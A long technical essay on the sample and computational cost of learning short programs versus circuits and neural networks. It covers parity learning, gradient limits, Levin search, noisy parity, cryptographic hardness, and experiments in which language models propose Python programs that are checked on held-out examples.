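To measure the advantage of a language A over a language B, let m_A(f, P) be the number of examples the learner using A needs for error ε with probability 1−δ, when f is the true rule and P the distribution of inputs. Pinon and colleagues define the sample-efficiency gain at input length n as

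G(A over B) = the largest value of m_B(f, P) / m_A(f, P),

taken over all distributions P and all rules f on n bits whose description in A has at most n^d bits, for some fixed d. A gain of 50 means that on the problem most favourable to A, the other learner needs 50 times as many examples. It says nothing about how common such problems are.

Some of the theorems concern a more cautious quantity, the "provable gain", which replaces m_A(f, P) with the number of examples the Occam bound gives for A. The provable gain is never larger than the real gain, because A needs at most that many examples.

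| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits over unrestricted programs | provable gain at most a constant |
| Unrestricted programs over circuits | gain at least of order 2^n/n |
| Programs limited to about n^c steps over circuits | gain at least of order n^(1−γ) for every γ > 0; provable gain at most of order n^c log² n |

The constant in the first row comes from the invariance theorem, since a program can run any circuit by including a circuit interpreter of fixed length. Any guarantee that holds because a circuit is short therefore also holds for programs, up to a constant factor. The theorem does not rule out a circuit learner doing much better than its guarantee on some problems.

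The exponential gain in the second row relies on a program that goes through all functions of n bits in a fixed order and works out how long a circuit must be to agree with each one on at least a fraction 1−ε of inputs. It stops at the first function for which this length exceeds roughly 2^n × (1−H(ε)) bits, and labels its input with that function. Such a function exists because there are far more functions than short circuits. The program has the same length for every n, so the program learner's sample size stays below a fixed limit, while the circuit learner needs a number of examples not far below the number of possible inputs. Nobody could run this program, because the list contains about 10^308 functions even for ten-bit inputs.

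If programs must finish within about n^c steps, comparing description lengths alone cannot establish so large a gain. A standard construction turns a Turing machine that runs for t steps into a circuit whose size is proportional to t log t times the number of the machine's rules. The circuit's description is therefore longer than the program's by a factor of at most order n^c log² n. For 100-bit inputs and c = 2, this bound is about 440,000, ignoring constant factors, so it still allows a very large gain.

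### Parity of all the bits

The nearly linear gain in the last row comes from the parity of all n bits, with random inputs. One program computes it for strings of every length:

```python
def f(x): return sum(x)%2
```

The program takes 189 bits, including its line break and end-of-text character. According to the Occam bound, 2,713 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, whether the strings are 100 bits long or a million.

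A circuit needs a separate input node for every bit it uses. If it ignores even one bit, it is right exactly half the time, because flipping that bit changes the parity but not its output. Any circuit that does better than guessing must therefore have at least n nodes.

With few examples, the circuit learner chooses a circuit too small to read all n input bits. A decision tree, which tests one bit at a time, can fit any m examples with at most m leaves, and it translates into a circuit of at most b × m nodes, where b is a fixed constant. If b × m is less than n, the shortest fitting circuit also has fewer than n nodes, so it ignores at least one bit and is useless on new strings. The circuit learner therefore needs at least about n/b examples, while the number the program learner needs does not grow with n. Pinon and colleagues state the gain as n^(1−γ) for every positive γ, although their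 argument seems to give n itself.

This proves that the gain eventually becomes as large as one likes, but not that there is any gain for strings of ordinary length. If the program learner really needs 2,713 examples, then even with b = 1 the argument guarantees a gain only for strings of more than 2,713 bits. The description lengths suggest that the advantage begins much earlier. Four gates compute the parity of two bits, so a chain of them computes the parity of n bits with 5n − 4 nodes in all. In the encoding that Pinon and colleagues use for circuits, the lengths are:

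| Input bits | Program | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 189 bits | 700 bits |
| 100 | 189 bits | 10,432 bits |
| 1,000 | 189 bits | 144,906 bits |

For 100 input bits, the Occam bound gives about 144,700 examples for the circuit, 53 times as many as for the program. Both figures are upper limits, so the actual ratio may be smaller. Pinon and colleagues show that the length bound is tight up to a constant factor on some problems, for programs and for reasonably large circuits, but parity may not be one of those problems.

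### Why the true growth rate is hard to settle

The nearly linear gain is far below the upper bound of n^c log² n, and narrowing this gap would answer well-known open questions in complexity theory.

If the provable gain grew faster than linearly, say as n^1.5, some rules would have short, fast programs but much longer circuits. The task of running a given program on a given input for the permitted number of steps is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A small circuit for this task would yield a small circuit for each of those rules, because one can fix the part of the input that holds the program. The task's circuits would therefore have to grow faster than linearly. Pinon and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had proved such growth for any problem in P, or even in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial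 time. The best lower bounds on circuit size were linear.

If the real gain is instead never more than roughly linear, whatever the time limit, then P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, known results would place in P some problems that no circuit of n² nodes can solve even approximately. A single program would solve such a problem for all n, while the circuit learner would need on the order of n² examples, so the gain would be quadratic.

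The gain is probably more than linear. Pinon and colleagues derive this from the assumption, also used in research on removing randomness from algorithms, that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. They apply such a problem to only the first a × log₂ n bits of the input and set the rest to zero. Exponential time on so few bits is only polynomial in n, so a program can solve the problem within a suitable time limit. The number of nodes a circuit needs is at least some power of n, and that power grows with a. Under this assumption, the gain can exceed any chosen power of n if the time limit is generous enough.

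### Networks that reuse their weights

All these results ignore the computation needed to find the shortest program or circuit, and Pinon and colleagues leave convolutional and recurrent networks for further work. Omitting recurrent networks matters a great deal for parity. A recurrent network reads the string one bit at a time and applies the same weights at every step. To compute parity, it only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. The same few weights therefore work for strings of every length, and the argument about circuits with fewer than n nodes does not apply.

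In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2022) prove a more general result for transformers. Their transformer runs the same layers T times, feeding each output into the next step, and each step imitates one step of a Turing machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network searches its earlier steps for the last one that wrote there. The number of examples needed is polynomial in the machine's number of states, the size of its alphabet and log T. A machine for parity has few states and runs for about n steps, so the number of examples grows only as a power of log n.

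For plain networks, Wei and colleagues obtain a sample size polynomial in the size of the circuit that computes the rule and only logarithmic in the width of the network, so a wide network need not require many more examples than a narrow one. Their learner minimises a loss that rewards answers robust to small changes in the weights. They call this loss computationally intractable to optimise, and their analysis also ignores the computation needed for search.

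The kind of training data also matters when a network reuses its weights. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares end-to-end supervision, which gives the learner only the input and final answer, with chain-of-thought supervision, which adds every intermediate step. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) show that reusing one step-by-step rule can make the sample size independent of the number of steps. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), their general bounds grow logarithmically with the number of steps under chain-of-thought supervision and linearly under end-to-end supervision. An earlier framework by Malach learned each step separately, and its guarantee grew linearly with the number of steps even with chain-of-thought supervision.

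Hidden parity takes few examples to learn if each example includes the running parity of the hidden bits after every position. Wherever the string has a one, the running parity flips if that position is hidden and stays the same if it is not. Once every position has contained a one at least once, the learner can read off the hidden set. The chance of this is above 99% after 14 random strings of 100 bits. But someone has to supply the running parities, which reveal most of the program.

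The proven savings are therefore over networks whose weights are each specified separately. For rules that repeat one operation many times, a recurrent network or a transformer may need nearly as few examples as a program.

### What gradients reveal about a parity

Ordinary networks fail on hidden parity because of how gradient training gets its information, not because the circuit takes too many bits to describe. A circuit for the parity of ten chosen bits out of 100 needs only 46 nodes, or 706 bits in the same encoding, compared with about 900 bits for the Python version. With unlimited compute for search, a circuit learner would have no trouble learning it.

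In learning theory's statistical query model, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, correct to within some tolerance. It does not see individual examples. The slope of a loss with respect to a weight is an average of this kind, so training on large batches is much like asking a series of statistical queries.

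Such queries are a poor way to find a parity. On random strings, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. For any query, each parity's correct answer differs by some amount from the answer for coin-toss labels, and the squares of these differences sum to at most one over all parities. If the tolerance is 0.001, at most a million parities can shift the answer by more than that, and for all the others the learner may receive the coin-toss answer. There are 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten positions, so the learner could need 17 million queries to notice that the labels follow a parity at all.

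Singhal and colleagues turn this into a bound on the number of examples for a simplified form of SGD. At each step, the procedure picks one weight and draws a batch of fresh examples. It computes the slope of the loss for each example, rounds it to one of 2^b values, and moves the weight according to the average. Suppose that for every parity of k bits out of n, this procedure reaches an error of at most 25% with probability at least 5/6. If there are N such parities, the total number q of fresh examples must be at least of order

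√N / 2^b.

The proof first uses a known reduction to replace the q rounded slopes with about q × 2^b statistical queries, each answered about as accurately as an average over q × 2^b examples. One more query measures how often the learned rule agrees with the labels. A successful learner's rule agrees at least 75% of the time if the labels follow a parity and 50% if they are coin tosses, so this query tells the two cases apart. Because parities are uncorrelated, distinguishing a parity from coin tosses requires on the order of N/t queries when each answer is as accurate as an average over t examples. Setting t = q × 2^b shows that q × 2^b must be at least of order N/(q × 2^b), and so at least of order √N.

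For ten hidden positions out of 100, √N is about 4 million. A learner that can check every candidate needs only about 64 examples. But the bound on SGD falls quickly as the slopes become more precise. Ignoring the constant factor, which the theorem does not specify, it gives:

| Bits per slope | 10 of 100 positions | 50 of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million examples | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
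| 16 | 63 | 4.8 × 10^9 |
| 32 | less than 1 | 74,000 |

With 16-bit slopes, which are common in practice, the theorem hardly restricts training on the smaller problem. The limit has to weaken as slopes become more precise, because a sufficiently precise slope can encode the whole example, and a procedure that can recover its examples can run any computation on them, including solving linear equations for the hidden positions. This fits the earlier finding that SGD with small batches learns parities from specially constructed starting weights.

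The bound holds for any network, any starting weights chosen without knowledge of the hidden positions, and any loss with bounded slopes. The procedure may also choose which weight to change based on earlier steps. However, the inputs must be uniformly random, and the procedure may use each example only once, to compute the slope for a single weight. Ordinary training changes all the weights at once and passes over the same data many times. Singhal and colleagues also bound how far rounding can move the weights from their values in an unrounded run, but this bound grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, so it is of little use for long training.

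The theorem's ban on using an example twice is especially important. Enumeration needs only 64 examples because it tests every candidate on the same ones, and it would need trillions if it had to draw new examples for each candidate. The theorem therefore cannot show that SGD with many passes over a small sample must fail. Singhal and colleagues train their networks with many passes over the same examples, 200 in the standard setting, and use AdamW, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The networks' failures are experimental evidence about ordinary training. The theorem does not predict them or rule out success with other settings.

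## The cost of searching for the shortest program

Trying every program in order of length requires few examples, but the number of candidates is enormous. With an alphabet of 128 characters, Singhal and colleagues count about 1.2 × 10^21 strings of length 10. A computer that tests a billion strings per second would take about 37,000 years to test them all. Each additional character multiplies the time by 128, and there are about 2 × 10^84 strings as long as the 40-character parity program.

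Most of these strings are not valid programs, and most valid programs fail on one of the first few examples, so most tests are short. But even if only one string in a billion billion were worth running, about 10^66 would remain. On average, drawing strings at random takes just as long as testing them in order.

A narrower language helps much more. If it can express only parities of ten positions out of 100, there are 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, and the same computer can check them all in under five hours. With twenty positions instead of ten, it would need about 17,000 years.

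### Time limits and universal search

The search needs a time limit because some programs never halt, but the limit is hard to choose. A low limit may reject the right program before it finishes, while a high one wastes time on infinite loops. With a limit of a billion steps, one infinite loop takes as many steps as a million candidates that each fail after a thousand.

Universal search, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Leonid Levin, avoids choosing a limit. It runs in phases. Phase k has a budget of 2^k steps, and a program of L bits gets 2^(k−L) of them. In phase 30, a 10-bit program runs for about a million steps, a 20-bit program for about a thousand, and a 30-bit program for one. The Kraft inequality guarantees that these shares add up to at most the budget. If no program has produced a solution, the next phase starts again with twice the budget.

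Suppose that some program of L bits produces a solution, and that running it and checking the result takes T steps. The search succeeds at the latest in the first phase where 2^(k−L) is at least T. That phase has a budget below 2 × 2^L × T, and all the earlier phases together cost less than that again, so

total time < 4 × 2^L × T.

In effect, the search tries programs in order of L + log₂ T, whose minimum is Levin's complexity Kt. Levin (2022) stresses in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that this differs from trying solutions in order of length, because a shorter proof may be much harder to find.

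The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the problem. If a 1,000-bit program can factor large numbers quickly, universal search can factor them too, and its running time grows no faster than the program's as the numbers get larger. The method is optimal in this sense. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) gives the original theorem, which states that for any search problem, some algorithm takes the best possible time, up to a constant factor and an added polynomial in the input length. Levin gave no method in 1973, and *The New AI* says only that the procedure above may be the one he meant.

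But for a 1,000-bit program, the constant is about 10^301. Levin points out that every bit the language wastes doubles the running time. He doubts that the constants must be huge, though, because brains that evolved for jumping in trees can prove Fermat's theorem, so they presumably contain an efficient general method of guessing. He calls this "just a feeling", and asks whether any algorithm for a hard search problem is so good that nobody could speed it up tenfold, even on an infinite subset of cases. A later algorithm by Marcus Hutter brings the multiplicative constant close to one, but adds a fixed amount of running time that may be just as prohibitive, according to *The New AI*. Trevisan (2010) asks in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

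### Problems that need no search

For some languages, a learner can compute a fitting rule directly. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown set of positions out of 100, and let s_i be 1 if position i is in the set and 0 if not. An example x with label y then says that

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₁₀₀s₁₀₀ = y (modulo 2).

Adding two such equations gives another true equation. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, keeps adding them to one another until each contains a single unknown. At least 100 examples are needed to determine the set completely, and 107 random ones are enough with probability above 99%. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the running time for m examples of d bits as order md², about a million steps here. Enumeration would have to go through 2^100 parities, about 10^30.

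If the learner knows that exactly ten positions are hidden, 64 examples almost certainly determine the set. But at least 2^36 parities fit those examples, and elimination does not pick out the one with ten positions. The learner can instead compute the parity of every set of five positions on each of the 64 examples, then look for two sets whose lists of parities add up to the labels. There are only 75 million sets of five, so this takes minutes at most.

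Rules of the form "if A, answer 1; otherwise, if B, answer 0; otherwise…" are also easy to find when every condition comes from a fixed, short list. The learner looks for a condition whose matching examples all have the same label, adds it to the rule as the next condition, removes those examples and repeats. If any such rule fits the sample, this procedure finds one that does.

A universal method can, in principle, find these shortcuts by itself. *A Universal Learning Algorithm* (Goldreich and Ron, 1997) applies Levin's idea to learning algorithms instead of rules. The resulting learner PAC-learns every class in time proportional to that of the best algorithm for the class, so for parities it would be as fast as elimination, up to a constant. But if elimination takes 400 characters of code, or 2,800 bits, and the search gives each program of L bits a 2^(−L) share of the running time, that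 constant is about 10^843. The published version also claimed that the learner used nearly the fewest possible examples. Goldreich and Ron withdrew that claim after David Soloveichik showed that no learner can be optimal in both running time and number of examples.

### Parity with noisy labels

Elimination stops working when some labels are wrong, because each addition combines the errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of r labels is correct with probability

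½ + ½(1 − 2η)^r.

Elimination over 100 bits typically adds about 50 examples to isolate one unknown. With 10% noise, the result is correct 50.0007% of the time.

Blum and colleagues use many more examples so they can add fewer together. They divide each input into blocks, pair up inputs that agree on the last block, and add each pair, which turns that block into zeros. Then they do the same for the next block. With five blocks of 20 bits, four rounds isolate an unknown by adding only 16 examples, and the answer is correct 51.4% of the time. A majority vote over several thousand such answers is enough to determine the unknown, but each run starts with about five million examples. For n bits, the time and the number of examples grow as 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than trying all 2^n parities.

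A 100-bit problem is still practical to solve when 10% of the labels are wrong. The chance that 100 randomly chosen examples are all correct is about one in 38,000, so a computer can run elimination on different sets until a result agrees with about 90% of the remaining examples. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, the chance falls to about one in 10^46. Esser et al. (2017) took 15 days on 64 processor threads to solve a 243-bit problem with one in eight labels wrong.

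The claim that noisy parity is hard is therefore about how fast the running time grows with the number of bits, and nobody has proved it. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) describes it as widely conjectured, even when the noise rate is as low as about 1/√n, which is one label in a hundred for 10,000 bits. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The problem is easier if the parity depends on only a few positions, since the learner can try every small set of positions.

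Extra data can sometimes replace computation. Mao studies a variant where each input has only k ones. With k = 4 and 1,000 positions, about a thousand examples contain enough information, but fast methods need on the order of a million. Both figures leave out constants and an equal allowance for noise. Mao proves that tests based on low-degree polynomials cannot do substantially better, which is evidence, but not proof, that the same limit applies to fast algorithms in general.

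### Rules that no fast learner can find

Sometimes a fitting rule is hard to find only because the learner must write it in a particular form. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant prove this for several classes of rules, assuming that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. For rules of the form "at least one of these three lists of conditions holds in full", the standard argument uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

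Each country is represented by one bit. Every country has a positive example in which its bit is 0 and all others are 1. Every pair of neighbours has a negative example in which both their bits are 0 and all others are 1. A valid colouring gives a rule that fits these examples. The red list requires a 1 for every country that isn't red, and the other two lists work the same way for their colours. A red country's example satisfies the red list. The example for a pair of neighbours violates it, because at least one of them isn't red.

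Conversely, any rule that fits the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each country takes the colour of a list that its example satisfies. If two neighbours had the same colour, both their examples would satisfy the same list, so that list could not constrain either country's bit. Their joint negative example would then satisfy it too, and the rule would not fit. A PAC learner for such rules could therefore colour maps, given examples drawn at random from this set and an error limit too small to allow a single mistake.

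This obstacle disappears if the learner may rewrite the rule as a set of three-way requirements. Neural networks benefit from similar freedom. Pitt and Valiant's list includes rules that output 1 when at least k of some chosen bits are ones. If each bit may instead have any real-valued weight, the rule becomes a single artificial neuron, and linear programming finds weights that fit the examples. A program learner may also choose any form, but requiring a short program removes some of this freedom. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) lists a limit on the rule's description length among the conditions under which researchers have proved PAC learning NP-hard.

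Cryptography gives stronger hardness results, which hold whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant pointed out that anyone with a public key can generate training data by encrypting random bits and pairing each coded message with its bit. Decoding is fast with the private key, so a small circuit can label every message correctly. But a learner that predicted the bits noticeably better than guessing would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant derived hardness for Boolean formulas, finite automata and threshold circuits of fixed depth. Such threshold circuits are small neural networks, so if the encryption is secure, no fast method, including network training, can learn every rule that a small network computes.

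A short program can be learnable from few examples and still take an infeasible amount of computation to find. Suppose each label is the first bit that the AES cipher outputs for a given input under a secret 128-bit key. In a language with AES built in, the program for this rule is little more than 128 bits long, and about 135 examples almost certainly rule out every wrong key. But no known method finds the key much faster than trying every possible key. A neural network that learned the rule from a feasible number of examples would have broken the cipher.

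All these results depend on unproved assumptions, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) makes clear. They also concern the hardest rules in a class. A photograph classifier need not resemble a cipher, so the theorems don't imply that programs or networks will fail on ordinary tasks.

### A fast version of Solomonoff's predictor

Hirahara and Nanashima study what would make universal prediction efficient. In their setting, an unknown randomised program of s bits produces a series of n-bit strings within t steps. Before each string appears, the predictor draws a guess from its own distribution. A round succeeds if this distribution is within ε of the string's true distribution, given everything so far, and all but a fraction δ of rounds must succeed. As in Solomonoff's theory, the strings need not be independent.

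The result assumes that a fast randomised procedure can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x and a time limit t, the estimate must be at least K(x) and at most K^t(x) plus a multiple of the logarithm of x's length. This is equivalent to assuming that a procedure can quickly compute K^t for most random strings and report failure on the rest. Under this assumption, a single predictor works for every such source, in time polynomial in t.

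The number of rounds can still be very large. For s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, the fully polynomial method needs on the order of 10^14 × n² rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A second method needs about a million rounds if it is given the total number in advance, but its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. Any predictor needs at least about 100,000 rounds, even with unlimited computation.

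Even with a fast way to estimate K^t, Solomonoff's formula is hard to use because it requires programs that reproduce the whole history. Hirahara and Nanashima divide the history into blocks and give the completed blocks to the programs as input, so a program has to reproduce only the unfinished block. If that block is very short, random programs reproduce it often enough for trial and error to work. Describing a sequence block by block could take far more bits than describing it all at once, but they show that, under their assumption, it adds at most on the order of log t bits per block.

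The assumption would break most of modern cryptography. A pseudo-random generator stretches a short secret, say 128 bits, into a million bits that look like coin tosses. Those million bits have low time-bounded complexity, because a short program containing the secret prints them quickly, whereas almost all truly random strings have high complexity. With a fast estimate of K^t, one could therefore tell the two apart, and no such generator would be secure. Since cryptographers can build a secure generator from any one-way function (a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert), one-way functions could not exist either. Secure digital signatures, password storage and almost all encryption depend on them.

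Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, which would make the assumption false. Weakening the assumption would not make the result compatible with one-way functions, because the pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program, and a learner that predicted its output would break it. So if secure cryptography exists, no fast learner can learn every short, fast program.

Without any unproved assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time algorithms that predicts the next bit of a sequence, to any fixed accuracy, whenever some polynomial-time method can. Like Levin's search, it has a large hidden constant from running a universal machine, and they say it may be too slow to be practical.

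### How earlier systems narrowed the search

Before language models, working systems mostly relied on a small language designed for one kind of task. Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, learns text edits. If a user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", Flash Fill looks for a short program that copies and joins pieces of text, and applies it to the remaining rows. One or two examples are often enough, because the language can express little besides such edits.

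Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in 1992, starts with a population of random programs. It keeps the more accurate ones and creates new ones by swapping their parts and making random changes. In one of Koza's standard demonstrations, it recovers the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x from 20 points. The method depends on partly correct programs having smaller errors, so it does not help with hidden parity.

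Jürgen Schmidhuber used universal search in 1997 to find simple neural networks. Each network had 100 inputs and a single layer of 100 weights, and the search looked for a short program that printed the weights. Piepenbrock's *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a reproduction he did with Simon Brugman, which used a machine with 13 instructions and three training examples per task.

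In one task, the network had to count the ones in its input, which requires every weight to be 1. The ninth program the search tried was correct. It consists of the numbers 1, 0, 2, 0, which mean "output the contents of cell 0, then jump back to cell 0". Cell 0 contains the program's first number, 1. In another task, the network had to add up the positions of the ones, so weight i had to equal i. The search found an eight-number program after trying 16,733 candidates. When Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced the output instruction with one that also had to specify which weight to write, the program grew by one number, and the search had to try 69,349 candidates.

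Three examples were enough partly because the labels were sums instead of single bits, so a wrong program was unlikely to match them by chance. Gradient training would do poorly with so few examples, since it changes only the weights of inputs that are nonzero in at least one of them. But these are toy problems, and the experiment gives no evidence that universal search could find programs of several hundred bits.

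A search can reach longer programs by reusing old ones. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) extends universal search to a series of problems, letting new candidates call or modify earlier solutions. DreamCoder (Ellis et al., 2021) builds a library of code fragments that shorten the combined description of the library and the programs it has already found. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need. On list-processing tasks, it learned a short sorting program that would take 32 function calls in the original language. The library reduces the search only for tasks that resemble earlier ones.

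### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression looks for a formula, built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, that fits numerical data. Knowledge of physics can reduce the search considerably. AI Feynman, a 2020 system by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, checks units and tests whether a formula splits into independent parts. It recovered all 100 equations in a set from Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71.

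*Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın, 2026) argues that small data sets can be enough for symbolic regression, even though finding the best formula remains computationally hard. Its error bound depends on how deeply the formula nests its operations and how strongly each operation can amplify a change in its input, rather than on the number of possible formulas.

The bound loosens quickly with depth. Each additional level multiplies it by K × b × √2 × L, where K is the number of operations available, b the number of inputs each takes, and L the largest amplification. With six two-input operations and no amplification (L = 1), three additional levels multiply the bound by about 4,900, and offsetting that takes about 24 million times as many examples. The Occam bound may be much tighter, because naming the seven operations that combine the parts of such a formula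 takes only 18 bits, although it must also count the bits for the numerical constants. In the paper's experiments, the gap between training and test error grew with depth and amplification, both of which appear in the bound. But the experiments fixed the depth of each formula in advance, so they provide little evidence about the search.

### Gradient search over discrete programs

Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, try to make programs optimisable with gradients. Their system, the Neural Language Interpreter, learns its own programming language from many small tasks. One network reads the input-output examples and proposes a program, a sequence of symbols from a learned vocabulary. A second network runs the program one symbol at a time. Training rewards correct predictions on a held-out example and penalises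 the use of many different symbols.

A discrete symbol cannot change gradually, so the system places a weighted mixture of symbols at each position. For a new task, it starts from several variations on the proposed program and adjusts the mixtures by gradient steps until the output fits the examples. As the search proceeds, it pushes each mixture towards a single symbol.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested the Neural Language Interpreter on sequences of length 20. In the first test, the training tasks shifted a sequence by one to five places, and the new tasks shifted it by six to ten. In the second, the system trained on large shifts and had to perform small ones. In the third, it had to combine two operations it had been trained on only separately. Every method they compared was nearly perfect on tasks like those in training. On the new tasks, a network that received the examples as part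 of its input scored 0%, 0% and 13%. The Neural Language Interpreter's first proposals, before gradient search, scored 0%, 0% and 17%, so learning a discrete language was not enough by itself. Macfarlane and colleagues report strong results on all three tests with gradient search.

These tasks suit the method because a shift by six is a shift by one repeated six times, and training provides the parts. Hidden parity would presumably remain difficult, since its gradients carry so little information about the solution. The final program also keeps its mixtures instead of rounding them to single symbols, so it has no short description to use in the Occam bound. Even a rounded program would be a list of symbols whose meanings are stored in a network's weights.

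## Using language models to propose programs

Universal search spends nearly all of its time on strings that no programmer would write. A language model trained on code gives such strings almost no probability, so a learner can draw candidates from the model instead of listing every string. The learner can then run each candidate on labelled examples and count the errors, so it doesn't have to assume that the model's programs are correct.

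### Propose and verify

Singhal and colleagues call their version of this method LLM-PV, where PV stands for "propose and verify". With half of its 200 labelled examples held out, the learner takes four steps:

1. Put the 100 training examples into a prompt that asks for a "concise Python function" to reproduce the labels and rules out trainable models.
2. Send this prompt to the language model up to five times.
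3. Discard duplicates, and programs that crash or give no answer on some example.
4. Run the remaining programs on the held-out examples and keep the one with the fewest errors.

The model gets no feedback from the held-out examples, so its proposals do not depend on them. The prompt does reveal that the rule is short, but a search in order of length also assumes this.

The number of proposals needed depends on the probability p that a single proposal is good enough, meaning that its error is at most ε. If the proposals are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k. Keeping this below 2.5% takes about 3.7/p proposals, which is 370 if p is 1% and 3.7 million if p is one in a million. Drawing random strings is the same procedure with p equal to 128^(−L) for a particular program of L characters. The language model therefore replaces a search over about 128^L strings with one over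 about 1/p proposals.

Nobody can calculate p in advance, but the number of proposals indicates how large it must be. Five proposals are enough at this level of confidence only if p is at least 52%.

### Thirteen tasks

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks with two equally common labels and inputs of length 100. Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking. "With tools" means that the model could write and run code while working on a proposal. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on nine of the tasks:

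| Task | Best trained network | GPT-5 labels inputs itself, with tools | GPT-5 writes programs, no tools | GPT-5 writes programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of ten hidden bits | 51.3 | 79 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Palindromes | 51.6 | 91 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Correctly nested brackets | 52.7 | 59 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Cellular automaton | 50.8 | 46 | 50.2 | 100 |
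| Primality | 58.9 | 62 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Primality of the input plus 47 | 60.3 | 56 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Components of a graph | 65.7 | 51 | 51.0 | 96.9 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.2 | 46 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

With tools, the programs also scored 100% on the other four tasks, which were two more parities and two searches for a fixed pattern. The "best trained network" is the best of three transformers with one to two billion parameters, each either trained from scratch or fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The scores in the second column come from 100 test inputs, so chance alone could move them by ten points, while those in the other columns come from 10,000.

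Tools made most of the difference. Without them, GPT-5-Thinking solved only the task of computing the parity of all bits. Three open models with 30 to 33 billion parameters, also without tools, mostly stayed near chance, although two solved that task. With tools, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 100% on eight tasks but only 52.9% on the cellular automaton.

Tools alone were not enough for two automated machine-learning agents, which also used GPT-5-Thinking with tools but built conventional trained predictors. AIDE-ML scored between 49% and 56% on every task. MLAgentBench scored about 33% on several tasks, but reversing its predicted labels would have given about 67%, so those scores may reflect faulty output.

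In a published reasoning trace for hidden parity, the language model used its tools to set up and solve linear equations modulo 2. The model had to suspect a parity and choose the right algorithm, but Gaussian elimination found the ten positions. With 100 random examples of 100 bits, one wrong parity also fits on average, and the held-out examples rule it out.

The cellular automaton required more exploration. Each bit of the input changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours, and the label is the parity of the resulting string. The trace shows the model trying simple parities and linear rules before it turned to features such as the number of times a 0 precedes a 1. This was a good choice, because some algebra reduces the whole task to:

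```python
def f(x): return (x.count("01")+int(x[-1]))%2
```

The hash task also has a short program, since Python's standard library includes SHA-256. If the model had proposed it, the held-out examples would have confirmed it immediately. But the labels look random, so nothing visible in the training examples points to SHA-256.

A program with the exact rule for shifted primality would score 100%, so the one that scored 80.6% must use a less accurate rule. It may check for small factors. If the non-primes are random numbers without factors of 2 or 5, rejecting those with a prime factor of 31 or less gives an accuracy of about 81%. On ordinary primality, rejecting only multiples of 3 would give 67%, more than any baseline achieved.

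The exact wording of the prompt mattered little. Singhal and colleagues tried five versions on five tasks. Every version scored 100% on four of the tasks, and scores on the fifth, shifted primality, ranged from 77.9% to 86.7%.

### More data, longer inputs and ordinary tables

To test whether more data would help, Singhal and colleagues trained a transformer with 75 million parameters on up to 100,000 examples per task. On inputs of length 100, it fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was only 50.7% on hidden parity, 50.4% on the cellular automaton and 59.9% on primality. LLM-PV solved all three tasks with 200 examples, and parity and primality with 100. The transformer learned the cellular automaton with 99.9% accuracy on strings of length 20, but there the sample covered almost a tenth of all possible strings. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch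 size using only 200 examples, so other settings may work better for the larger samples.

Another experiment used 200 training examples of length 10 and test examples of length up to 100. The networks' accuracy fell towards chance as the inputs grew, while LLM-PV kept its accuracy on pattern matching and the parity of three hidden bits by writing programs that work at any length. No PAC guarantee covers the longer strings, because they come from a different distribution, so the success depends on the language model tending to write general code.

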